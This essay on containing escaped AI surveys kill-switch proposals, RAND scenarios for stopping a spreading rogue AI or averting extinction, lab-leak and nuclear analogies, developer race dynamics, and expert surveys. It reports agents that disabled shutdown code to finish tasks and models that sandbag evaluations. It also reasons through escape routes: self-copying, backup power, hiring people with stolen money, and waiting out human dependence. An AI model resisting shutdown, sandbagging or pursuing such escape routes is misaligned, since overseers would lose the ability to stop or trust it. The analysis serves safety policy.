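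Before a company gives a model more freedom, it has to judge how the model will behave with it. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December, acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation. It reports the surprising result that some models that often reasoned about what a test was checking for obeyed warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use.

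These results are encouraging for ordinary products because they suggest that tests can help developers choose between models. They are much less useful for deciding when to release a superintelligence from containment, since they do not cover cases where an AI has a real opportunity to take power.

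## Scenario studies of stopping a system that has escaped

People could probably stop an escaped AI system if it ran on a few machines they could find and control. They might have no reliable way to stop one that had spread around the world. Even that system might need people to run power stations, make chips and repair machines. This would give it a reason to keep people alive but not to leave them in charge, and automation could eventually remove the need for them.

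### One machine and many copies

In Diena.lt's *Pasaulyje auga nerimas*, a Lithuanian version of a report by the news agency AFP, University of Toronto computer security specialist Nicolas Papernot explains that whoever runs an AI agent can use a kill switch to take away the computing power it needs. Stopping the agent becomes harder if it can operate outside its original environment. If someone used AI to spread malicious software that copied itself, he says, people would have to stop all the copies at once, device by device.

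A missed copy matters because it can make more. Suppose, for illustration, that people remove a fraction *r* of all the copies each day and that the remaining ones then double. Each day the number of copies changes by a factor of:

2 × (1 − *r*)

If an escaped system has 1,000 copies, the copies double each day, and people remove 90% of them a day, the number falls by 80% a day and the average number left after five days is less than one. If people remove only 40% a day, the number grows by 20% a day and there are more than 6,000 copies after ten days. The last copies would probably also be harder to find than the first.

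In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point says that AI is already on phones, laptops and data centre networks, and that people would have to find all of it before they could shut it down. This is true of AI in general, but the largest models are far too big to run on a phone. An escaped system of that size would need a lot of powerful hardware, which would narrow the search unless the system could make a smaller version of itself that was still dangerous.

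Even a system in a known building could be hard to switch off quickly. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could quickly and lawfully cut the electricity to an escaped AI. They think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on hardware that officials could identify. If the company refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court to force a shutdown, and a system that could copy itself elsewhere might do so before a judge ruled. Even after a power cut, backup generators might keep the system running, as on-site power did when data centres lost their grid connection in two recent events.

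A software switch would be faster, but only if the system did not tamper with it. Világgazdaság's *Piros gombot akarnak az AI-hoz, Amerikában már törvénybe is foglalnák* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents worked on tasks that a shutdown mechanism would eventually interrupt. Some models changed or disabled the shutdown code to finish the tasks. As in the off-switch game, whether such a switch works depends on the system's goals and beliefs, so a switch on separate hardware outside the system's control would be safer.

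### Proposals for a kill switch

In September 2026 a co-founder of Anthropic told the BBC that kill switches might need to become mandatory, according to AFP's *Can we shut down AI?* (2026). Several American politicians have proposed similar requirements.

| Proposal | What it would do | Who would decide on a shutdown | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's executive order | Has experts and state bodies study how to encourage or require emergency stops | Not yet settled | Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 18 September 2026 |
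| AI Kill Switch Act | Requires developers of some advanced systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down | Developers, or the Secretary of Homeland Security in a catastrophe | Members of Congress introduced it in late July, but it had stalled by September |
| AI Emergency Button Act (Senator John Kennedy's version) | Requires developers to have an emergency stop | Mainly the developers | The Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track a bill of this name on 16 September |

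Newsom's order starts a study and does not yet require any company to build a kill switch. Nearly two years earlier, he had vetoed a bill requiring kill switches, as The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) points out. He said he was acting now because President Trump was doing nothing about the problem, according to AFP's *California governor signs order to explore AI 'kill switch'* (2026).

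The two federal bills differ on who should control the switch. Világgazdaság notes that a government with this power could interfere heavily in private companies, while developers would have to decide whether to stop their own products while racing competitors. Colgan and colleagues think current proposals focus too much on who should decide and too little on how to carry out the decision. A switch also helps only if its holder recognises the danger. OpenAI could have stopped its tests before the attack on Hugging Face, but it misread the first warning.

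Shutting down a widely used system would harm the people who rely on it. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio told ITPro that businesses could lose essential AI tools overnight. Papernot expects a shutdown to become harder to use as institutions automate more of their work. The AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses this by letting developers slow a system or restrict access to it first, but a gradual response would give a dangerous system more time to act.

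Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that AI companies are already building ways to stop AI systems in an emergency, but researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

### RAND's three options for a worldwide emergency

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), Vermeer, a scientist at the American research organisation RAND, considers a much worse situation than the one Colgan and colleagues describe. He assumes that an AI has spread around the world, or soon will, and that it poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic threat to humanity and the US government. He then examines three responses that could have global reach and that the United States might be able to carry out alone and at short notice.

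| Option | Intended effect | Likely damage to society | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space | Electromagnetic pulses damage electronics and power networks on the ground | Massive damage to power, communications and computing, and possibly nuclear war | Buildings shield equipment, and the AI might use protected machines or backups |
| Worldwide internet shutdown | Copies of the AI can no longer spread or coordinate | Severe disruption to industry, finance, public safety and the armed forces | The internet has many alternative routes, and the AI might create others |
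| Specialised AI tools | The tools compete with the AI for computing power, or find and delete it | Less than the other two options, if people keep control of the tools | The AI might defeat the tools, or people might lose control of them |

The nuclear option would need a huge number of explosions. Vermeer estimates that each could produce a strong enough pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres. The Earth has about 150 million square kilometres of land, so covering a tenth of it would take:

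15,000,000 / 100,000 = 150 explosions

Nobody can be sure how much equipment even the strongest pulse would destroy unless someone sets one off. A windowless metal building could reduce the pulse inside to a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may be particularly well shielded. The attack might therefore cripple the electricity supply that people need to fight the AI while leaving many of the AI's computers intact. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the attack for the start of a war and retaliate.

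Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but very difficult. The government could try to disrupt the system that directs traffic between networks, the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, or the physical connections. Vermeer considers the directory the most feasible target because most of the organisations that run its central servers are based in the United States. But stored copies of the directory would keep many connections working for about a day, and an AI might not need the directory. The physical network has more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, over 1,000 exchange points and many private links.

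A successful shutdown would only stop the AI from spreading. People would still have to remove it from every infected machine and organise this work without the internet.

Vermeer finds the AI tools more promising, though still highly speculative. One kind, which he calls digital vermin, would copy itself widely and use up the computing power that the rogue AI needed. The other, hunter/killer AI, would search for the rogue AI and delete it. Strict limits might make a hunter too weak to win, but a hunter independent enough to win might itself go rogue. This is close to Carlsmith's problem of finding trustworthy help against a superintelligence. The hunter could have an important advantage in computing power, because people could give it whole data centres while the rogue AI had to steal from scattered machines.

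The three options could be used in sequence, with AI tools first, then an internet shutdown, and nuclear explosions as a last resort. The tools would come before the shutdown because they spread through the internet and could not follow the AI to new machines without it. Vermeer thinks even all three together might not be enough.

He concludes from the comparison that existing technical tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution, that governments should plan and coordinate their responses before a crisis, and that preventing such a crisis is extremely important. The first conclusion applies only to the options he examined, which did not include local measures, such as cutting power to particular data centres, or attempts to deter or persuade the AI. If several governments had agreed in advance to shut down their own data centres, they might achieve more than the United States could alone.

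### RAND's study of human extinction

An AI that people could not stop might still be unable to kill everyone. Vermeer and two colleagues at RAND examined this possibility in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, published in May 2025. Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try.

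They examined three scenarios:

- Nuclear war. They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction by this means. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, people are so numerous and widely scattered that some would probably survive.
- Disease. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually restore the population. The AI would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team could not determine whether extinction was likely, but could not rule it out.
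- Deliberate heating of the planet. Ordinary climate change would leave some habitable places, but a few hundred million tonnes of much more powerful greenhouse gases might not. The team considered this a true extinction threat, although The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025) quotes them as saying that it is unclear how AI might help to cause it.

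The team therefore neither confirmed nor ruled out extinction. The obstacles to killing everyone are large, but they might be overcome in two of the scenarios, and an attacker could combine several methods. The team also warned that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

Vermeer's team concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it had that objective, gained control of key physical systems, persuaded people to help while hiding its actions, and kept working without human maintenance. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI that meets all four conditions, perhaps unintentionally.

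RAND's team found that none of its three scenarios would plausibly lead to extinction unless someone intended it. That finding doesn't cover an AI that gradually took over the land and energy people needed. Such an AI could kill everyone as a side effect of another goal, as in Bostrom's example of the giant computer.

In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory criticises RAND's study. It argues that a superintelligence would have no reason to limit itself to three methods that humans had chosen. It also argues that taking control requires far less killing than extinction does, and that an AI in control could then take as long as it liked to cause extinction. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about 0.01% of the country's population.

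One reader replied that RAND had deliberately limited its study to extinction and that the critics were changing the question. That is a fair defense of RAND, but existential catastrophe also includes permanent loss of control, so the study cannot settle how likely AI is to cause such a catastrophe. In the Dutch example, foreign armies freed the Netherlands five years after it surrendered, but a worldwide takeover would leave nobody outside to free people.

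Vermeer does not think the risk of extinction justifies stopping AI development, because people highly value its benefits. He recommends AI safety research, fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on powerful greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics. Several of these measures would make it harder for an escaped system to do damage, even after containment had failed. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult, but we should try* notes that such defences, if successful, would also protect against people who used an AI to seize power, which containment alone cannot do.

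### How long AI would depend on people

The fourth requirement is surviving without human maintenance, and AI's current inability to do so may be people's strongest remaining advantage. RAND's team writes that if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". An AI that understood this would have a good reason not to kill everyone before it could maintain that infrastructure without them.

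The different kinds of dependence would protect people for different lengths of time. A system without electricity stops as soon as its backup supply runs out, but one without new chips can keep using its old ones. If 10% of its remaining chips failed each year, about 59% would still work after five years. A strike by power workers would therefore take effect much sooner than one by chip makers.

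How long this lasts depends on how quickly machines can replace the workers. Suppose robots and automatic systems can do 1% of the work needed to keep an AI running. That share has to double about 6.6 times to reach 100%, which takes about 20 years if it doubles every three years and a little over three years if it doubles every six months.

The last few tasks might take much longer to automate than the calculation suggests. A chip factory that could automate everything except repairing one essential machine would still need a person to repair it. Slow growth would give governments time to notice which jobs mattered most and keep people in them. With fast growth, companies might automate the last of these jobs before anyone had decided whether they should.

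Critics also reply that an AI could get human help without replacing anyone. The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that it could steal money from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people, who would not have to know who was paying them. Governments could freeze suspicious accounts, but only if they discovered the payments. An AI that already controlled a country could order people to work, just as human rulers depend on their subjects' labour without giving them power.

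An AI that expected companies to build better robots anyway might also wait, cooperating until it no longer needed human workers. Meanwhile, people would grow more dependent on AI, so switching it off would become more disruptive each year. Diena.lt reports that the computer scientist Jean-Gabriel Ganascia of Sorbonne University considers this growing dependence a more concrete danger than an AI developing a will of its own.

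### What the authors of a scenario decide in advance

The results of these studies depend partly on which abilities the researchers give the AI. In his study of global responses, Vermeer considers an AI that might survive without human maintainers. In the extinction study, that ability is one of four that an AI would first have to acquire. If the AI in the first study still needed people to repair its machines, they might be able to weaken it by refusing to work, without nuclear weapons or a worldwide internet shutdown.

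Some findings depend much less on these choices. The number of explosions needed to cover a tenth of the Earth's land depends mainly on physics and geography, so it would be much the same however capable the AI was. But Vermeer's doubt about an internet shutdown depends partly on his assumption that a capable AI could find other ways to communicate, which he cannot test because no such AI exists.

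A scenario can show what a plan would require, but not how likely the scenario is. RAND's extinction team gave no probability, and Vermeer doubts that such predictions are much use to policymakers. Failing to find a way for AI to cause extinction is also weaker evidence than finding one, because a single workable method would prove the danger real, while a superintelligence might think of a method that the team had missed.

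*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US national security officials and had to recommend a response to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Such an exercise can test whether officials would understand the situation and agree on what to do. Governments could also use it to find gaps in their emergency plans. Because the organisers have to decide how the AI reacts, the exercise cannot show whether the response would work.

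## How well other dangerous technologies have been contained

Governments have slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, and laboratories almost always keep dangerous pathogens from escaping. But both have failed often enough to cast doubt on whether every AI developer would contain its systems for as long as necessary. AI would be harder to contain in most respects, although it needs huge numbers of specialised chips, which governments could control.

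### Suleyman's account of how technologies spread

*The Coming Wave* (2023), by Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, is about containing whole technologies. *From the Page* (Suleyman 2025), an excerpt from the book, defines containment as the power to "control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies", whether people are still developing them or already using them. A longer definition, which the blogger Wally Boston quotes, includes cultural, legal and political means as well as technical ones.

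According to Suleyman, inventors quickly lose control of what people do with their inventions. Thomas Edison meant the phonograph to record people's thoughts and help the blind, and was horrified when most people just wanted to play music. Refrigerator makers did not intend their CFC coolants to damage the ozone layer. Suleyman counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies, meaning those with uses throughout the economy. According to a review published by Air University, his view is that all 24 spread indiscriminately around the world.

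This count is weaker evidence than it looks, because a technology is called general-purpose only after it has spread widely, so the list would leave out any that governments had stopped early. CFCs are also a partial counterexample, since governments agreed in 1987 to phase them out and have ended nearly all production. Manufacturers had found substitutes, which made the agreement much easier. Suleyman's narrower "humanist" systems could substitute for general superintelligence, but only if they satisfied the companies and governments that wanted the general kind.

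Suleyman does recognise exceptions. A hostile reviewer in Raspberry Pi Official Magazine calls his examples cherry-picked and is surprised by his claim that nuclear weapons are the only technology anyone has successfully restricted. But Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* reports that he also cited aviation as a case of successful containment, because strict licensing had made aircraft "unbelievably safe".

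Aviation is a different kind of success, because regulators made aircraft safer without stopping them from spreading all over the world. Regulators learned much of what they know by investigating crashes, none of which threatened humanity. People might not get the chance to learn from a mistake with a superintelligence.

In another review, Mitcham and Fuchs estimate that Suleyman spends three-quarters of the book arguing that containment is not possible, although he keeps insisting that it must be possible. The records of pathogen laboratories and nuclear weapons provide a closer test of whether containment is possible than a list of inventions does.

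### Infections and escapes from laboratories

Laboratories that handle microbes work at one of four biosafety levels (BSL). BSL-1 is for microbes that rarely harm healthy adults, and BSL-2 is for moderate hazards such as *Salmonella*. BSL-3 laboratories handle pathogens that can cause serious disease when inhaled, such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and control airflow to keep the pathogens inside. At BSL-4, which is for pathogens such as Ebola, staff work in sealed suits or with sealed cabinets. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports that 51 BSL-4 laboratories were operating in 2023. Nobody knows how many BSL-3 laboratories exist, but there are at least thousands.

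*Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues, 2023) lists 309 infections among laboratory staff and students, eight of them fatal, and 16 escapes, all found by searching journals, databases and news reports. In 12 of the escapes the pathogen got past the laboratory's outer barrier. Mistakes in following procedures caused 69% of the infections.

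Most of the escapes did not make anyone ill, but a few were serious:

| Place and date | What happened | Known human cases |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, 2004 | SARS infected laboratory staff and spread outside | 11 |
| Pirbright, UK, 2007 | Foot-and-mouth virus leaked from damaged drains and reached nearby farms | None reported |
| Lanzhou, China, 2019 | A vaccine factory used expired disinfectant and released *Brucella* bacteria | 10,528 |

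A high biosafety level did not always prevent accidents. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* notes that a SARS infection in Taiwan in 2003 came from a BSL-4 laboratory.

The true numbers are almost certainly higher. According to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*, few countries require laboratories to report accidents. Canada does, and *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) counts 361 confirmed exposures there between 2016 and 2022. Exposure often does not lead to infection, but *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022* (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) reports two suspected infections in 2022 alone, while Blacksell and colleagues found only three in Canada in more than two decades.

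People also have reasons to hide accidents. Manheim and Lewis (2022) point out in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* that workers may fear blame and laboratories may fear losing funding. The paper lists 71 accidents and deliberate releases, only three of which appeared in an earlier review of medical papers.

Their list includes the 1977 influenza strain that infected millions of people, which they classify as an accident of unclear origin. It also includes the 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, which killed at least 100 people. The Soviet Union was making biological weapons there despite having joined the treaty that banned them, and for years it blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. A government that secretly broke an agreement to contain AI might be just as reluctant to admit that an AI had escaped.

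### Estimating the rate of escapes

Klotz and Sylvester (2014), in *The Consequences of a Lab Escape of a Potential Pandemic Pathogen*, estimate the rate from US government data. Between 2004 and 2010, four workers in BSL-3 laboratories caught infections that nobody detected or reported at the time, so they could have carried a pathogen home. An average of 292 registered laboratories operated during those seven years, which makes 292 × 7 = 2,044 laboratory-years. The estimated rate is:

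4 / 2,044 ≈ 0.002, or 0.2% per laboratory per year

If ten laboratories worked for ten years at this rate, the chance of at least one escape would be:

1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.18, or 18%

This is the same kind of calculation as the earlier one with 20 contained AI systems, but with a failure rate based on real accidents.

Four infections are too few for a precise estimate. Even if the data were otherwise perfect, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.05% to 0.5% a year, which gives a ten-year risk of roughly 5% to 40%. The total laboratory-years also include BSL-2 and BSL-4 laboratories, but the infection count does not, so Klotz and Sylvester think their estimate is too low.

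However, these infections did little harm. CIDRAP's *Select-agent safety reports find little public health risk* says the US data contained 11 infections, none of which killed anyone or spread to another person. The microbes involved rarely pass between people, whereas a new strain of influenza might spread easily.

Other data give very different rates. The table converts several published estimates to the same scale of ten laboratories over ten years, assuming the yearly risk stays constant.

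| Source of the estimate | Risk per laboratory per year | Risk for ten laboratories over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Four infections in US laboratories | 0.2% | 18% |
| Early official assessment of a planned animal-disease laboratory in Kansas | 2.4% | 91% |
| Revised official assessment of the same laboratory | 0.002% | 0.2% |
| Klotz's later estimate from US select-agent reports | 0.25–0.34% | 22–29% |
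| Klotz's later estimate from National Institutes of Health reports | 1.6–2.9% | 80–95% |

The last two rows use figures from Klotz (2019) for 14 institutions that had created airborne strains of bird flu. The two assessments of the Kansas laboratory differ by a factor of about 1,000. The National Research Council, which advises the US government, criticised the lower estimate for assuming unrealistically few human errors.

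Estimates of pandemic risk vary even more. *Gain-of-Function Research* quotes one estimate of 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year and the virologist Ron Fouchier's estimate of one pandemic in 33 billion years. Fouchier started from the same data but assumed that his laboratory's special precautions would greatly reduce the risk. Experts disagree this much about familiar microbes in buildings they can inspect, so a precise failure rate for containing a superintelligence would deserve little trust.

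A pathogen that escapes from a laboratory does not always start an outbreak. In *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) give a 5% to 60% chance that a single accidental influenza infection would start one. In simulations of a virus like the one that causes Covid-19, Cohen, Ren and colleagues found that one infected worker caused an outbreak of at least 50 people 42% of the time. Testing staff once a week reduced this to between 20% and 30%, depending on how good the tests were and how soon infected workers isolated.

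High-security laboratories do not normally do this testing. Researchers told Cohen and Ren's team that managers might consider it unnecessary or expensive, or think false alarms would be disruptive. AI companies could neglect useful precautions for similar reasons, even if they don't want to take a large risk.

### Why nuclear limits were partly enforceable

The basic design of a nuclear bomb has been public knowledge for decades, but the material for one is hard to make. Natural uranium is less than 1% uranium-235, the type that bombs need, while the uranium in weapons is normally about 90%. Reaching that level usually takes thousands of centrifuges. The alternative is plutonium, which requires a reactor and a plant to separate it from used fuel. Satellites can often spot these facilities, and inspectors can measure the material, install cameras and look for traces of undeclared work.

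The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, allowed the five countries that had already tested nuclear weapons to keep them. The other members promised not to acquire any and to accept inspections, and in return they got help with civilian nuclear technology. The five also promised to negotiate about disarmament.

Ten countries have built nuclear weapons, and nine still have them: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa, the tenth, built six bombs and then dismantled them. This is much better than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he said that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s.

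The treaty also had serious gaps. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea joined but later announced its withdrawal, and it tested a bomb in 2006. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors visited its declared sites, and they discovered how large it was only after the 1991 Gulf War.

The treaty came 25 years after the first nuclear explosion. If countries took that long to agree to limit superintelligence, several might already have built it. Even a treaty that limited the technology to five countries would leave each of them with a system to contain, and unlike a nuclear weapon in storage, that system might try to escape.

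Malo Bourgon, the head of MIRI, nevertheless finds this history somewhat encouraging. In Clearer Thinking's *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), he says that many intelligent people in the 1950s reasonably expected nuclear weapons to keep spreading until there was a nuclear war. He admits that humanity was also lucky. Luck is a poor basis for a containment plan, but fewer countries got the bomb than these people expected.

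### Comparing pathogens, nuclear weapons and AI

| | Dangerous pathogens | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | A small sample can reproduce | Every bomb needs more scarce material | People can copy the files cheaply but need powerful chips to run them |
| Visibility | A laboratory can look like an ordinary building | Production plants are large and leave traces | Large data centres are easy to see, but their calculations are not |
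| Commercial demand | Mostly for vaccines and research | None for the weapons, some for nuclear power | Enormous |
| Number of actors | Thousands of laboratories | Nine states | A few leading developers and many others close behind |
| Behaviour | Pathogens mutate but do not plan | Weapons do nothing until people use them | A system may plan its own escape |

AI is much harder to contain because it is easy to copy. A model with a trillion parameters, the numbers that a system learns in training, takes up about one terabyte if each parameter needs one byte, so it fits on a portable hard drive. Unlike someone who stole a nuclear bomb, someone who stole the model could make as many copies as they liked. If a company published the files, nobody could reliably get them all back. Bourgon says that Chinese companies are much more willing than American ones to publish their models.

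The chips are easier to control than the files. Suleyman told Axios that people can keep control of AI because it depends on physical chips and cables. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and Bourgon wants governments to track where the chips go. Inspectors could visit data centres as they now visit nuclear plants, but an inspector who sees thousands of busy chips cannot tell whether they are being used to design a medicine or train a superintelligence. Bourgon hopes engineers can eventually build chips that prove what kind of work they are doing without revealing everything else.

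Commercial demand would make strict limits on AI expensive, though not necessarily impossible. Governments slowed the growth of nuclear power even though it was valuable, and Bourgon thinks they went too far. But countries could burn coal or gas instead, whereas a company that gave up a more capable AI might lose its customers to a competitor.

Taboos can discourage people as well as laws can. Bourgon estimates that tens of thousands of people have the skills to genetically alter human embryos, but scientists have a strong taboo against it, and those who break it lose their funding and their reputation. The taboo works fairly well because occasional violations harm few people. A taboo would be much less reassuring if a single violation could lead to a global takeover.

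Past failure rates are a poor guide because AI may plan. If a laboratory worker forgets to change a filter, a virus can escape only by chance. But the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face searched for weaknesses, and a more capable system would probably find more of them. A precaution that fails randomly once in a thousand times might fail every time against a system that could choose when to test it.

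### Safety levels for AI

Anthropic's 2023 *Responsible Scaling Policy* introduced AI Safety Levels, which are loosely modelled on biosafety levels. The idea is that models become more dangerous as they become more capable, so a company should strengthen its security and other safeguards to match.

Matching containment to the level of danger is a sensible way to avoid treating every chatbot like a superintelligence, but it is easier for biologists, who usually know what disease a microbe causes before they choose a laboratory for it. An AI developer has to train a model before measuring what it can do, and the model might deliberately do badly on the tests. By the time the developer discovered that a model was dangerous, it would already be running under protection chosen for a weaker one.

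Classification can also make people careless about the lower levels. In the review by Blacksell and colleagues, 81% of infections involved microbes in the second-lowest of four risk groups. More people work with these microbes, but Blacksell and colleagues suggest that staff may also take fewer precautions with them because they seem less dangerous. AI developers could likewise take too few precautions with a model classified at too low a level.

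### The race between developers

Developers may have reasons to hurry even if all of them would prefer to be careful. Suppose that two equally capable developers are competing for a prize worth 100, and that each can be careful or rush. If they make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one rushes, it has a 90% chance. Suppose also that any rushing brings a 10% risk of a catastrophe in which nobody wins and each loses 100. The average results for one developer are:

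| Its choice | The other is careful | The other rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 50 | −1 |
| Rush | 71 | 35 |

Each developer does better by rushing, whatever the other does. But if both rush, each gets 35 instead of the 50 it would get if both were careful. This is the collective-action problem Suleyman describes, in the form of a prisoner's dilemma.

The problem changes if the risk of catastrophe is 30%:

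| Its choice | The other is careful | The other rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Be careful | 50 | −23 |
| Rush | 33 | 5 |

Now a developer should be careful if it expects the other to be careful, and rush only if it expects the other to rush. In this example, the change happens at a risk of about 21%. Above that level, an agreement would mainly have to assure each side that the other was keeping it. Below that level, it would also need penalties for cheating.

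Bourgon makes a similar point when he says that "nobody wins in a race to be the first to lose control". He thinks leaders would behave very differently if they believed the risk was as high as he does. But developers would have to agree about the danger. If there were ten developers, the least worried one might start a race that the others felt they had to join.

Anthropic's policy shows the effect of competition. The company once promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped that promise for cases where it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This may be reasonable for one company, since a pause could let a less careful rival take the lead. But if every company reasoned this way, none would pause while the race was close.

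### Attempts to coordinate in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to slow down and promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

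These promises are a useful start, because outsiders could help each company check what the others were doing. But letting in evaluators is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a lead. Companies had already paused some of their own work after the year's incidents, but a joint limit on the pace of development would be a much harder test. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

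Bourgon thinks people should not rely on companies' goodwill, just as they would not let private companies build nuclear weapons because the current owners seemed responsible. He wants the United States and China to begin with small agreements that both would find useful. One would stop companies from publishing models that are very good at hacking. Each country could check this easily by seeing what the other's companies released. Later agreements could require advance notice of large training runs, and eventually limit them.

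In his May interview, Bourgon complained that the two governments had no good official channel for discussing AI. By late September, after a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, the United States had announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on superintelligence, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). This was quick progress, but the channel and the dialogue do not themselves limit AI. Trump said the same month that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026).

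## What experts say in surveys

In the latest round of the best-known survey of AI researchers, about half of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. Experts' estimates vary enormously, mainly because they disagree about how AI will develop and whether people could recover from failures. Surveys cannot settle whether containment would work.

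### The AI Impacts surveys

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four rounds of the survey. In each, the researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Researchers | Year by which they saw a 50% chance of such machines |
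|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

The expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. If the later answers are more accurate, people have much less time to develop strong barriers.

AI Impacts collected answers for its 2024 survey in December of that year but did not publish them until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six conferences and journals in 2023. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 replies after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%.

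*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Their median estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5%. The mean was higher, at 16.2%, because some researchers gave very large figures. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

The median doubled between the two surveys, but the mean rose by only about two points, so opinion may have changed less than the medians suggest. People tend to choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, and a median can jump from one to the other when only a few people change their answers. Both surveys took place before the incidents of 2026, so they don't reflect researchers' reactions to those incidents.

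### Researchers who did not answer

The 2023 survey had a response rate of 15%, which is a serious weakness because researchers who worry about AI may be more likely to complete a survey about it. One reader of Grace's (2024) post *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* made this criticism. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* also argued that the survey may have been biased towards alarm.

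In 2024, 1,489 people answered a question about the probability of extinction or disempowerment, and 51% of them, about 760 people, put it at 10% or higher. Those 760 are about 4% of everyone AI Impacts invited. Among everyone invited, the share who would give at least 10% could be anywhere from about 4% to about 96%, depending on how the people who didn't answer would have responded. Neither extreme is plausible, but the survey alone cannot show where in that range the true share falls.

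In 2023, AI Impacts found that most of the groups it compared had responded at similar rates. This makes some kinds of bias less likely, but it doesn't show how worried the non-respondents were. The bias could also be in the opposite direction. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented in the 2024 survey because those companies now publish less. These researchers may know more about the newest systems, but they also have a financial interest in them.

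### How the wording changes the answer

In 2023, AI Impacts asked each respondent one of three versions of the question. One was general, one added a time limit, and one asked about the same outcome happening because humans could not control future advanced AI.

| Version of the question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
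| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 19.4% |

The third version should not get a higher figure than the first, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe. For example, a terrorist group might use an obedient system to make a deadly virus. Different people answered each version, so no individual necessarily contradicted themselves, but the group asked about the narrower event gave it a higher probability than the other group gave the broader one.

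The gap probably arises because mentioning a particular cause makes the outcome easier to imagine. A researcher asked only about "AI advances" might think of better medicines and search engines, while one asked about a failure of control is already thinking about a dangerous system. The gap is therefore better evidence of the effect of wording than of how likely people are to lose control. It is also larger than the change in the mean answer to the general question between 2023 and 2024.

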